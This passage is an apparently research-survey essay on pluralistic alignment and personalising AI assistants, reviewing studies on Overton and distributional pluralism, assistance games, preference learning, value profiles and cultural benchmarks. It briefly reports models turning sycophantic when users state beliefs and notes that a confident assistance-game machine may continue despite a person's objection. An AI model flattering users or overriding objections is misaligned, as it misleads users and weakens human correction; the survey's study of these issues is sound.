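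The larger model still determines what reaches the user. On average, its replies reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material from none of them. A community could therefore have its own model and still be left out of the summary. Wu and Bodhwani point out that weighting every component equally can also cause problems, because splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence, much as adding rewordings of an answer favors that answer in a Borda count.

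Community models also need text from each community. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) try to avoid this by using what a pretrained model has already learned about a group. They start with random answers to survey questions for, say, Turkey. A search procedure then changes the answers and mostly keeps the changes that make each answer easier for the model to predict from the others. The final answers go into a prompt as examples, which an assistant uses to predict how Turks answered other questions.

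With these examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted 71.7% of countries' answers correctly, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the survey itself. The consistency of the examples seems to matter more than their accuracy. When the researchers made the examples less consistent but no less accurate, the model's performance fell by about eight points, to its level with no examples.

A model's picture of a country can be consistent and still wrong. The method did not significantly improve results for Nigeria or Russia, and it made them worse for Brazil. For Nigeria, accuracy rose by more than thirty points, to 70%, after the researchers supplied four human answers to the questions on which the model was least certain. With four answers to randomly chosen questions, accuracy was 42%. Asking people a few well-chosen questions may therefore improve accuracy a lot where a model has little information.

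However, the test counted only a country's most common answer as correct. A model with a perfect score could tell the daughter what most people in her country think and never mention other views. The score therefore measures steering towards a majority, and is little evidence of whether the model reflects disagreement within the country.

### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism needs a measure that compares all the shares. Wu and Bodhwani describe total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of shares and halves the sum:

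distance = ½ × (|difference on option 1| + |difference on option 2| + …)

The distance runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for answers with no overlap. Suppose 70% of people choose one option, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model chooses them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is only ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

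A model can match the overall views of a population perfectly and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size and a question with two options. If we apply their numbers to care at home, 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour it. A model that reverses these figures still gets the overall share right, at 50%.

| | People who favour care at home | Model's answers for them | Distance |
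|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For each group, the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The model matches the overall population exactly but misrepresents both halves. A developer who tested only the national average would miss the error, while a daughter who asked what people like her believe would usually get the other group's opinion. Testing each group separately reveals the error, but small groups have few respondents, so estimates of their shares are less certain.

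The most direct way to match a population is to train on its survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the American poll questions in OpinionQA. The training minimises

loss = −Σ (share of people who chose an option) × ln(model's probability for it)

If people split 70% to 30% between two options, a model that gives the more popular one a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39. A model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, which a model gets by matching the 70% to 30% split.

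The gains carried over to questions Jo had kept out of training. The average Wasserstein distance, which treats a shift to a neighbouring option as a smaller error than a shift to a distant one, was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards. Much of this improvement may come from lower confidence rather than better knowledge of people. When Jo flattened the original model's probabilities by one fixed amount, without changing which option it ranked highest, that alone reduced the distance to 0.17.

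The same doubt applies to the gains across topics. When Jo trained the model on one subject, such as religion or politics, its answers on almost every other subject also moved closer to the public's. Jo attributes this to people's opinions on different subjects being related, and the largest gains fit that explanation. For example, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions. The widespread smaller gains are harder to interpret, because a model that had only learned to be less certain would also improve on nearly every subject.

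Answers in people's own words were harder to match. Jo trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which 100 people complete prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." On new questions, the total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The side effects were also hard to predict. Training on polls lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge. Training on *Family Feud* raised them, but the model then told jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its stories unfinished. A larger model might do better, but Jo tested only this one.

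Spectrum Tuning uses more varied data. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes a collection of more than 40 datasets in a single format. The model has to infer from the context how a particular source answers, and then produce similar answers. The source might be one person whose judgements follow a pattern, or a population whose answers vary. The model learns to infer how much variety a task calls for, so it does not need to memorise the results of one survey.

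Sorensen found that pretrained models match the distribution of human responses better than ordinary assistants do, but follow instructions poorly. Spectrum Tuning improved on pretrained models in both respects in Sorensen's tests. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes it as the first known method to outperform pretrained models at matching human distributions. If so, developers may not have to choose between a usable assistant and one that reflects varied human views.

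### Who decides which views are reasonable

An Overton reply has to leave some views out. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They also allow developers to add safety limits, and they admit that drawing the boundary badly can create false balance. If an uncle insists that nobody survives a year in a care home, the assistant should check the claim instead of presenting it as one perspective among several.

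The definition also depends on which population is counted. A duty that nearly everyone in the daughter's community accepts might be excluded because only 1% of her country supports it. In OvertonBench, participants define the range instead of the developer, but they were all Americans. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that tested Overton pluralism by country or social group. They propose asking several groups about the same question and recording which views each group considers defensible, including views it rejects.

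Pluralists can fairly reply that a developer who chooses a single answer also decides which views to exclude, and excludes far more of them than a pluralist would. It is easier to justify to the aunt a decision about whether the duty is among the reasonable views than a decision about whether it is correct.

### An answer drawn at random

Giving each view as often as people in a population hold it is a poor way to advise one person. With the shares given earlier, a randomly drawn reply has a 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen user. An assistant that always gave the most popular answer would agree with 50% of users. Random replies give people in the smallest group a 20% chance of hearing their own view instead of no chance, but the daughter could ask twice and receive opposite advice for reasons unrelated to her father.

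Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend distributional pluralism for other uses, such as simulating a population or testing a survey. A health service estimating how many families would accept a care home, for example, would need accurate shares of opinion. They warn that a model that copies these shares will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. An assistant could tell the daughter what share of people hold each view without choosing its advice to her at random.

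### Advice or a list

A daughter who has not slept for three nights may find a survey of opinion useless. Even for readers with more time, adding views has drawbacks that coverage scores don't measure. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of a reply, and that longer replies are harder to read.

But an Overton reply can do more than list the views. Her father falls at night, so under all three views someone has to be with him then, and the assistant can start by saying so. It can then give a plan for each view: a rota if the family should care for him, the cost of a night nurse if paid help is acceptable, and questions for the staff if a care home is. She would get advice without having to accept the assistant's priorities, though she would still have to choose a plan.

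It is less clear what an assistant should do once she has said what she believes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' replies with the claims people make in open discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those claims when a user revealed a belief. The paper treats this as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Leaving out the other views would hide what she wants to know if she has asked whether her duty really requires her to give up her job. But if she has already decided and asks for a rota, repeating the case for a care home would only get in her way.

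## The view that assistants should follow the person they serve

A daughter who asks for a rota has already decided where her father will live, and on this view her decision is reason enough for the assistant to help. The assistant should find out what she wants, including the parts she hasn't mentioned, and help her do it. It doesn't need to share her sense of duty or tell her how many people agree with her. If her cousin wants to move his own father into a care home, the assistant should help him equally well.

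This view avoids much of the argument over who writes a common standard and which opinions count as reasonable. People who will never agree about old age can use the same system without settling the matter. The view also sets a different test from pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an assistant may predict one user accurately but misrepresent the public's disagreements, or match the public but give that user an unsuitable answer. An assistant that follows its user still needs some limits to protect other people, including her father.

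### A machine that is unsure of its goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this view a mathematical form, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine both act, and they receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what she wants, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possibility, so it can do well only by learning what she wants and providing it.

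In an assistance game, the machine's aim is always to serve the person, and it learns how from her behaviour. It does not adopt her goals as its own. A machine that did so after watching her make coffee every morning would end up trying to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the machine initially considers every value equally likely. She makes two items while the machine watches. It can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose it expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, its average estimate of θ falls to 1/6, and the expected rewards are

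90 staples: 90 × 5/6 = 75

50 of each: 50 × 1/6 + 50 × 5/6 = 50

90 paperclips: 90 × 1/6 = 15

The machine therefore makes staples, which gives the person a reason to teach it. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the machine to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50, so she would give up 0.02 now and gain 4.1 later by making one of each.

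The machine has a reason to ask her, because her answer could improve its choice. When it is unsure what she wants, it also has a reason to stop if she tells it to, because her objection is evidence about what she wants. This reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain, so a machine that is confident but wrong may continue despite her objection.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that once the machine can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act on its average estimate. That can be a poor result for everyone. If half of people want only staples and half want only paperclips, the machine makes 50 of each, although each person would rather have 90 of the kind they want.

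The first games were tiny, and later work made them larger and more realistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the computation and dropped the assumption that the person acts rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used a building task in Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals. Working with a simulated human, its assistant completed 27% of the target structures itself. The regular structure of houses helps a machine guess the rest of the plan, but a family's wishes for a frail father are less regular, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

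### How a good guess can fail an unusual user

Suppose 90% of the people who ask about a frail father want answer X, which starts from the carer's health, and 10% want answer Y, which starts from duty. One of them, a daughter, mentions that her aunts visit every day, and users who want Y are four times as likely as those who want X to mention something like this. The odds that she wants Y rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, so X is still the better guess.

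A second cue of the same strength raises the odds to 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The numbers below are for 1,000 users, assuming that 80% of Y users and 20% of X users give each cue.

| Cues given | Users who want X | Users who want Y | Chance that such a user wants Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cue | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| First cue | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| Both cues | 36 | 64 | 64% |

An assistant that sees only the first cue and always picks the more likely answer gives X to everyone. Its probabilities are all correct and it is right for 90% of users, but it is wrong for every user who wants Y. With both cues, it still gives the wrong answer to 36% of users who want Y, compared with 4% of those who want X. The second cue must also be independent of the first. If nearly everyone whose aunts visit daily also writes in a particular language, the assistant learns almost nothing more from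 the language.

Language models fall short of these ideal calculations. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models up to 50 film ratings from a new user, with titles and genres hidden, and asked which of four types of viewer the user was. Larger models became more confident in the right type as they saw more ratings, but remained less confident than ideal updating would make them. They also didn't reliably use their inferences to predict the user's other ratings.

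### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant can also simply ask. If her answer would settle the matter, a question is worthwhile when

cost of asking < chance that the best guess is wrong × cost of a wrong answer

Suppose answering the assistant's question takes the daughter 1 unit of effort and a wrong answer from the assistant sets her back 10. After the first cue, X has a 31% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is 3.1 and the assistant should ask. Before any cue, the expected loss is 1, so asking just breaks even. If she could correct a wrong answer with a one-line reply that takes 2 units, the expected loss after the first cue would be 0.62, and the assistant should answer and let her correct it.

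*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison and takes into account that the user may correct it later. In tests, the assistant did more of what users wanted than the alternatives did, and it asked fewer questions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weighed the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

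OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* reproduces, is based on similar reasoning. The assistant should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the request is too unclear. One of the rule's examples of a serious mistake is sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. By this standard, an assistant can draft the daughter's rota by guessing which sibling takes Sundays, but it should check before writing to a care home to accept a place.

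How much of a task an assistant completes can also depend on how much time it thinks the user has for questions. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing information. The model completed 64.9% of the steps when the person it could ask was a supervisor, but 56% when the prompt described a busy executive whom it should rarely interrupt, even though each question to the executive helped more. An assistant that wrongly assumes a tired carer wants no questions could likewise leave more of the carer's task unfinished.

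### Learning from a person's choices

An assistant can ask a user fewer questions if it has already learned something about them. Researchers who study how assistants can do this learning often use *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which records both what people say they want from AI and which replies they chose. Its 1,500 participants described their backgrounds and values in a survey, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and explained the choice. Unlike most earlier collections, PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

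The conversations support personalisation in one respect, because no model pleased a majority. In the representative American sample, even the best model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others picked at random. Chance alone would give 25%, so people agreed to some extent, and some of the disagreement probably came from how well each model happened to answer that day. But when religious and irreligious participants asked the same question, such as whether God exists, individual differences in their ratings remained.

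The conversations also show that personalisation is hard. The qualities people had called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices, so an assistant might not be able to predict from a short questionnaire about AI which reply its user will prefer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak relationship.

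Variational preference learning tries to infer a user's tastes directly from her choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a hidden user variable, z, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, z) − r(B, z)))

The same answer can now have different rewards for different users. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a person's choices and estimates z, with a range of uncertainty. A second network uses z to score new answers. Together, the networks learn to predict each person's other choices, and training penalises estimates of z that are far from a common starting point.

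| Simulated users and model | Accuracy with pooled rewards | Accuracy with a user variable |
|---|---|---|
| Two types, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two types, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four types, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Each simulated user followed a simple rule, such as always preferring the more honest answer. Poddar and colleagues also removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so pooling had little chance of success. Their results show that a few choices can identify which of several known types a user belongs to. Real people's preferences are less simple, and the gain had already shrunk with four types. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that its method was the most accurate of those it compared on a benchmark built partly from PRISM, at 65.21% when averaged across groups of similar users.

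The encoder can also stop carrying information about the user, in which case the system would treat everyone alike while appearing to personalise. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this failure by reversing all of a person's choices to create an imaginary opposite. The encoder has failed if it gives both people nearly the same value of z. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports that the encoder broke down in two simulated robot tasks.

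### Choices that raters never had

These methods can't detect a preference that the available choices don't let a person express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, a religious user has to pick one of them, and her choice will look like a preference for secular replies.

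Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected the replies to express different values, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models wrote replies in English, almost all the replies were secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a single model generated four replies independently, the chance that at least one was traditional averaged 15%.

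As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", so that each reply made similar ones less likely.

| Chance that four replies include at least one that is | Generated independently | Generated together |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival-oriented | 30% | 53% |

They then tried to train models towards each kind of value. When trained on the usual replies, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, the models beat the untrained ones only about half the time. When trained on replies that one model had generated together, they won about 70–90% of the time. A language model both chose between the replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data, but not whether real users would be happier with them.

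Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Participants typically held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can learn much more about each person. Even so, four replies generated together still lacked a traditional option 40% of the time. An assistant that asks the daughter to choose between options could also omit a traditional one, so it should let her give an answer it hasn't offered.

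### Profiles written in words

A hidden variable is a list of numbers that its owner can't read. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use a short description instead. One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes down the values that seem to explain them. Another uses the description to predict the person's remaining ratings. To measure how much the description keeps, they compare prediction errors:

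share kept = (error knowing nothing − error with profile) / (error knowing nothing − error with past ratings)

If the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with the ratings and 0.93 with the profile, the profile keeps 0.07/0.10, or 70%, of the reduction in error that the ratings give. The best profiles kept more than that on all four large datasets tested. These profiles also predicted ratings better than demographic details did on four of the five datasets that included such details. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where party affiliation is very informative. A daughter could read her profile and strike out an incorrect sentence, which she couldn't do with z.

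Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested whether value profiles could change an assistant's advice. They selected 152 very different profiles from the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans, which score each person on 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory. They also had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In a sample of real chatbot requests, 25% of those seeking personal advice contained such a conflict.

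The system first rates each value's relevance to the request as 0, 0.5 or 1. It multiplies that rating by how much the user cares about the value compared with her own average, and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose the daughter scores 1.2 on protecting nature, 1.0 on tradition, 0.8 on caring for those close to her and 0.5 on personal security. For a question about her father, the relevances might be 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, giving products of 0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.25. The assistant should therefore stress tradition and care, and ignore her strong views on nature.

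Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using this information on Llama 3.1 8B. They had a language model rate the values in each reply, then calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's own priorities. Another model rated each reply's reasoning from 1 to 5.

| What the assistant received | Match with user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
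| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details barely helped, which supports following the person rather than her group. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying the whole profile. Selecting values may weaken reasoning less than it appears to, because human readers rated the resulting replies 3.88, compared with 4.10 for unpersonalised replies.

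Human readers also noticed less personalisation than the correlations might suggest. When 51 people rated the values in replies on a six-point scale, the relevant-values prompt raised ratings of the targeted values by only 0.19. They didn't rate replies from the last method. More importantly, nobody in the study received advice on a problem of their own and said whether it suited them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose to measure consistency with a profile instead of satisfaction. Their evidence shows that an assistant can shift its emphasis towards a user's priorities, but not whether the user would find the advice better.

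The gains were also uneven. Users who put power, status or achievement first got the poorest match under every method, and those who put care for others first generally got the best. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults are harder to overcome for the first group, which would mean that personalisation is least effective for the users whose values differ most from those defaults.

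### When the client is an organisation

A hospital that deploys an assistant may want it to follow the hospital's policy. Suppose the hospital gives priority for home visits to patients who fall, but the assistant gives it to patients who live alone. If most patients who fall also live alone, the two rules will usually give the same result, and someone reviewing the assistant's decisions may find nothing wrong. But a man who falls and lives with his daughter would lose the priority that the hospital meant him to have.

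Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, looked for such differences by estimating how much weight each decision-maker gives each fact about a case. They scored how closely a model's weights matched the organisation's, from 1 for the same relative weights to −1 for opposite ones.

They first used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models' scores for how closely their weighting matched the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and models with higher scores also predicted its decisions more accurately (correlation 0.85). A description of the court's past weighting helped some models a great deal, with GPT-5.4-nano's score rising from −0.21 to about 0.70.

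In the second case, a set of old German credit decisions, two models had similar accuracy but applied different rules. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and was 52.5% accurate, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% and was 48.3% accurate. A bank that looked only at accuracy would miss this large difference in who got a loan. But a coin toss would score 50% on this sample, so the models were similar mainly because both did the task badly. The case shows that accuracy can hide a difference in rules, but provides little evidence of how often it does so among competent models.

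The credit data also raise the question of whether an assistant should follow its client at all, because the bank's past decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett described the bank's weighting to five models, the models relied more on legitimate facts such as the length of the loan, but four relied less on foreign-worker status. This could reflect training against discrimination or a general difficulty in adopting an unfamiliar policy. The study covered only two organisations, too few to show which pattern is typical.

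### Sparse data, privacy and changing values

Most users give an assistant little to learn from, and Chen and colleagues found that data about individuals in PRISM barely improved predictions. Methods that use data from similar users help, but they work worst for people who resemble few others. Asking better questions is more promising. In a simulated robot task, Poddar and colleagues achieved the same performance with half as many questions by choosing the most informative ones. To help the daughter with her father, an assistant may need only her answer to one question about what her family expects.

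Privacy is harder to protect, because a record of someone's deepest values is sensitive and could help others manipulate her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed consent that users can withdraw as a precondition for using profiles. Keeping each person's data separate helps, but it worsens the shortage of data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) tries to offset that shortage by sharing only combined patterns from other users. Assistants could also store less about each person. Sorensen and colleagues found that assigning people to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as individual profiles on two of their four large datasets. Neither approach protects the father and the aunts, whose lives the daughter describes without asking them.

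The most serious objection is that people's values conflict and change. The original assistance game assumes that the person knows what she wants and that her wants stay fixed. The daughter may feel equally bound to her father and her children, and have no settled ranking for the assistant to discover. After a year of night shifts, she may come to think that duty allows a care home. An assistant that relies on her old profile would then hold her to a view she has given up, while one that follows her latest click might mistake exhaustion for a change in her values. An assistant could instead remind her of what she said before and ask whether she still believes it. *PRISM-X* (2026), for which 530 PRISM participants returned two years later to test personalised models, offers some support for involving people this way. Participants preferred active personalisation to passive, although the tuned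 models also became more sycophantic.

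## Whether models can represent a community without stereotyping it

An assistant that knows little about the daughter could rely on what it knows about her community. One that presents a range of views also needs this knowledge, because it has to describe her community's view fairly to people who don't share it. Models readily change their answers when a prompt tells them to speak for a group, but the new answers may be no closer to what the group's members think.

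### Moving a model and improving it

Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing a model with real members of the group twice:

improvement = distance from members' answers before steering − distance after steering

Suppose 70% of the daughter's community would keep a frail father at home. With two options, the total variation distance between two distributions is the difference between the shares they give to the same option.

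| | Share favouring care at home | Distance from members | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the community | 70% | – | – |
| Model's default | 40% | 0.3 | – |
| After a cautious steer | 60% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After a heavy steer | 100% | 0.3 | 0 |

Heavy steering moves the model three times as far as cautious steering but brings it no closer to the members' views. The model no longer underrates their sense of duty, as it does by default, but it now caricatures them as a group in which nobody disagrees.

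Wu and Bodhwani also want to test questions on which groups hardly differ. Suppose 90% of people inside and outside the community think that the father should have a say, and the model's default matches them. If steering cuts the model's figure to 50%, the improvement is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and the model's answers now show a disagreement between the groups that doesn't exist. A good average over many questions could hide this. They add that an improvement should hold when the prompt is reworded and should not affect unrelated abilities.

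The test can be no more accurate than the survey behind it. If the 70% came from a random sample of 50 members, its margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, more than the distance remaining after the cautious steer.

### What a group label brings out

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told four models to speak as members of 16 American groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. They also recruited 3,200 people, some to answer as themselves and some to imitate a group they didn't belong to. They could then check whether the models' answers were closer to those of the members or the imitators.

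One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models were significantly closer to the imitators in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 gave a view on immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine the answer.

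Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write online, so a passage that names a group may well come from someone outside it. This would explain why the problem also affects White Americans, who rarely remark on their own race. The researchers found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was offensive, a task on which the label made little difference.

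The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants described using different pronouns and disagreeing with other people's ideas of who counts as non-binary.

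Two simple changes helped a little. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought its answers closer to those of people in that group. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, added variety, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers were as varied as people's.

These models date from 2023. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models to predict web text, but they make no claim about models that learn from text linked to its authors' identities.

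### Too little difference or too much

Newer models can flatten or exaggerate, depending on the prompt. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far simulated countries differ from one another:

divergence preserved = average distance of simulated countries from their shared average / the same distance for real countries

Chae and colleagues had four open models simulate 300 people per country, using six values questions for six countries and a personality test for three. A score of 100% means that the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. The model understates the differences if the score is lower and exaggerates them if it is higher.

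When given only a country label, the models exaggerated the differences between countries every time, with scores from 184% to 501%. When given detailed profiles of imaginary respondents, they understated the differences, with scores from 14% to 59%. Yet the detailed profiles usually matched each country's real answers best. For Qwen3.5-27B on the values questions, the average error was 0.085 with detailed profiles and 0.247 with the label alone. A developer who checked only the average error would therefore choose the method that removed most of the differences between countries.

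The usual error score doesn't capture the flattening of differences between countries, because real countries' answers differ from each other much less than models' answers differ from people's. On the values questions, making all six countries' real answers identical would create an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical error.

Some of the flattening may come from the profiles, since Chae and colleagues drew their details from the same list for every country. Their score also doesn't measure whether the model matches answers to the right country. A model that gave Kenya's answers for Germany and Germany's for Kenya would still score 100%, so the score needs to be read alongside a comparison with the answers of people in each country.

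Training a model on survey answers can also make its answers for different countries too similar. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as people of a given country, age, class and education. Agreement with real respondents rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But the models' answers varied less by country. Among humans, the average difference between answers from people in different countries is 37.9 on the paper's scale. For the models, it was between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward.

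The agreement score partly rewards this, because a model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with more people than one that gives each answer as often as people do. The trained models chose the most common human answer more often than people do. Jo's method avoids this incentive by training on the share of people who gave each answer.

### Tests built with particular societies

International surveys ask everyone the same questions, which may not be the ones that matter most in a given place. For *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 205 Sri Lankans online in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Of 51 values, they kept the 40 that more than half of respondents endorsed. They then built 1,000 test questions. In each, a model reads two statements and says whether one, both or neither is justifiable. Sri Lankan students of various ethnic backgrounds checked every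 question.

| Model | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 63.9% |
| Command-R | 71.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training on Sri Lankan values | 72.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after full training | 92.5% | 80.1% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, before training | 81.3% | 65.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, after lighter training | 73.0% | 40.8% |

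The best models did about as well in Sinhala as in English, so the gap isn't inevitable. Local training helped Qwen a great deal, though some of the gain came from learning the answer format. Qwen gave an unusable answer 18.2% of the time before training and never did afterwards. Aya Expanse got worse after training, and Muthugala and colleagues suspect it needed different training settings.

Across all the models, accuracy was highest on fairly concrete values such as determination (75.2%) and environmentalism (73.0%). It was lowest on morality (54.0%), multiculturalism (56.2%), ambition (57.0%) and authority (57.6%), where people are more likely to disagree about what the value requires. Each value had about 25 questions on average, so a few hard questions could account for some of the difference.

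A high score may reflect general good sense and fluent Sinhala more than knowledge of Sri Lanka. Many of the 40 values are common everywhere, and asking for a Sri Lankan rather than a universal judgement made little difference to the answers. Sri Lankans also had less influence over the training data than over the test. GPT-5-Mini generated about 150,000 English examples from news articles, Google Translate converted them to Sinhala, and Sri Lankan annotators checked samples. The test has no Tamil version, although the survey had one.

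*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) gave the Igbo of Nigeria a larger part. Its 296 questions, written from community sources and each checked by native speakers, cover family, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs, and social customs. One proverb means that a family shares its resources among the extended family first and the nuclear family second. A model that picks the wrong option that everyone should get an equal individual share replaces the Igbo rule with Western individualism.

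Eight models answered each question by choosing from four options. For a sample of 59 questions, they also explained the answer in their own words, and an Igbo linguist scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on accuracy, richness, language and fit to the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully accurate. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87.0% and 2.3%. No model except Gemini gave fully accurate explanations more than 4.5% of the time.

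Choosing is easier than explaining, partly because a model can rule out options that sound wrong. Six of the eight models were not significantly less accurate in Igbo than in English, and Gemini was more accurate, so the Igbo language is not to blame for the poor explanations. Most models wrote fluently about customs they had got wrong. Out of 8 points, Gemini averaged 4.3 and the next four models about 3, with most of their points coming from language and fit.

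The study has weaknesses. One person scored every explanation, and the accuracy and richness scores were identical each time, so the four measures amount to three. The models are well behind current ones. Still, the study gives a reason to distrust automated scoring of cultural knowledge. When Gemini was used to score the other models' explanations, its scores agreed closely with the linguist's on language but hardly more than chance on accuracy, and they were too high. Many of the studies of pluralism and personalisation rely on automated scoring.

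### A daughter who rejects the norm

Both tests remove disagreement before any model is tested. Muthugala and colleagues discarded values that fell short of a majority, and Uzor and colleagues changed or removed questions on which native speakers couldn't agree. A test with right answers needs a rule like this, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a model understands what members of a community disagree about.

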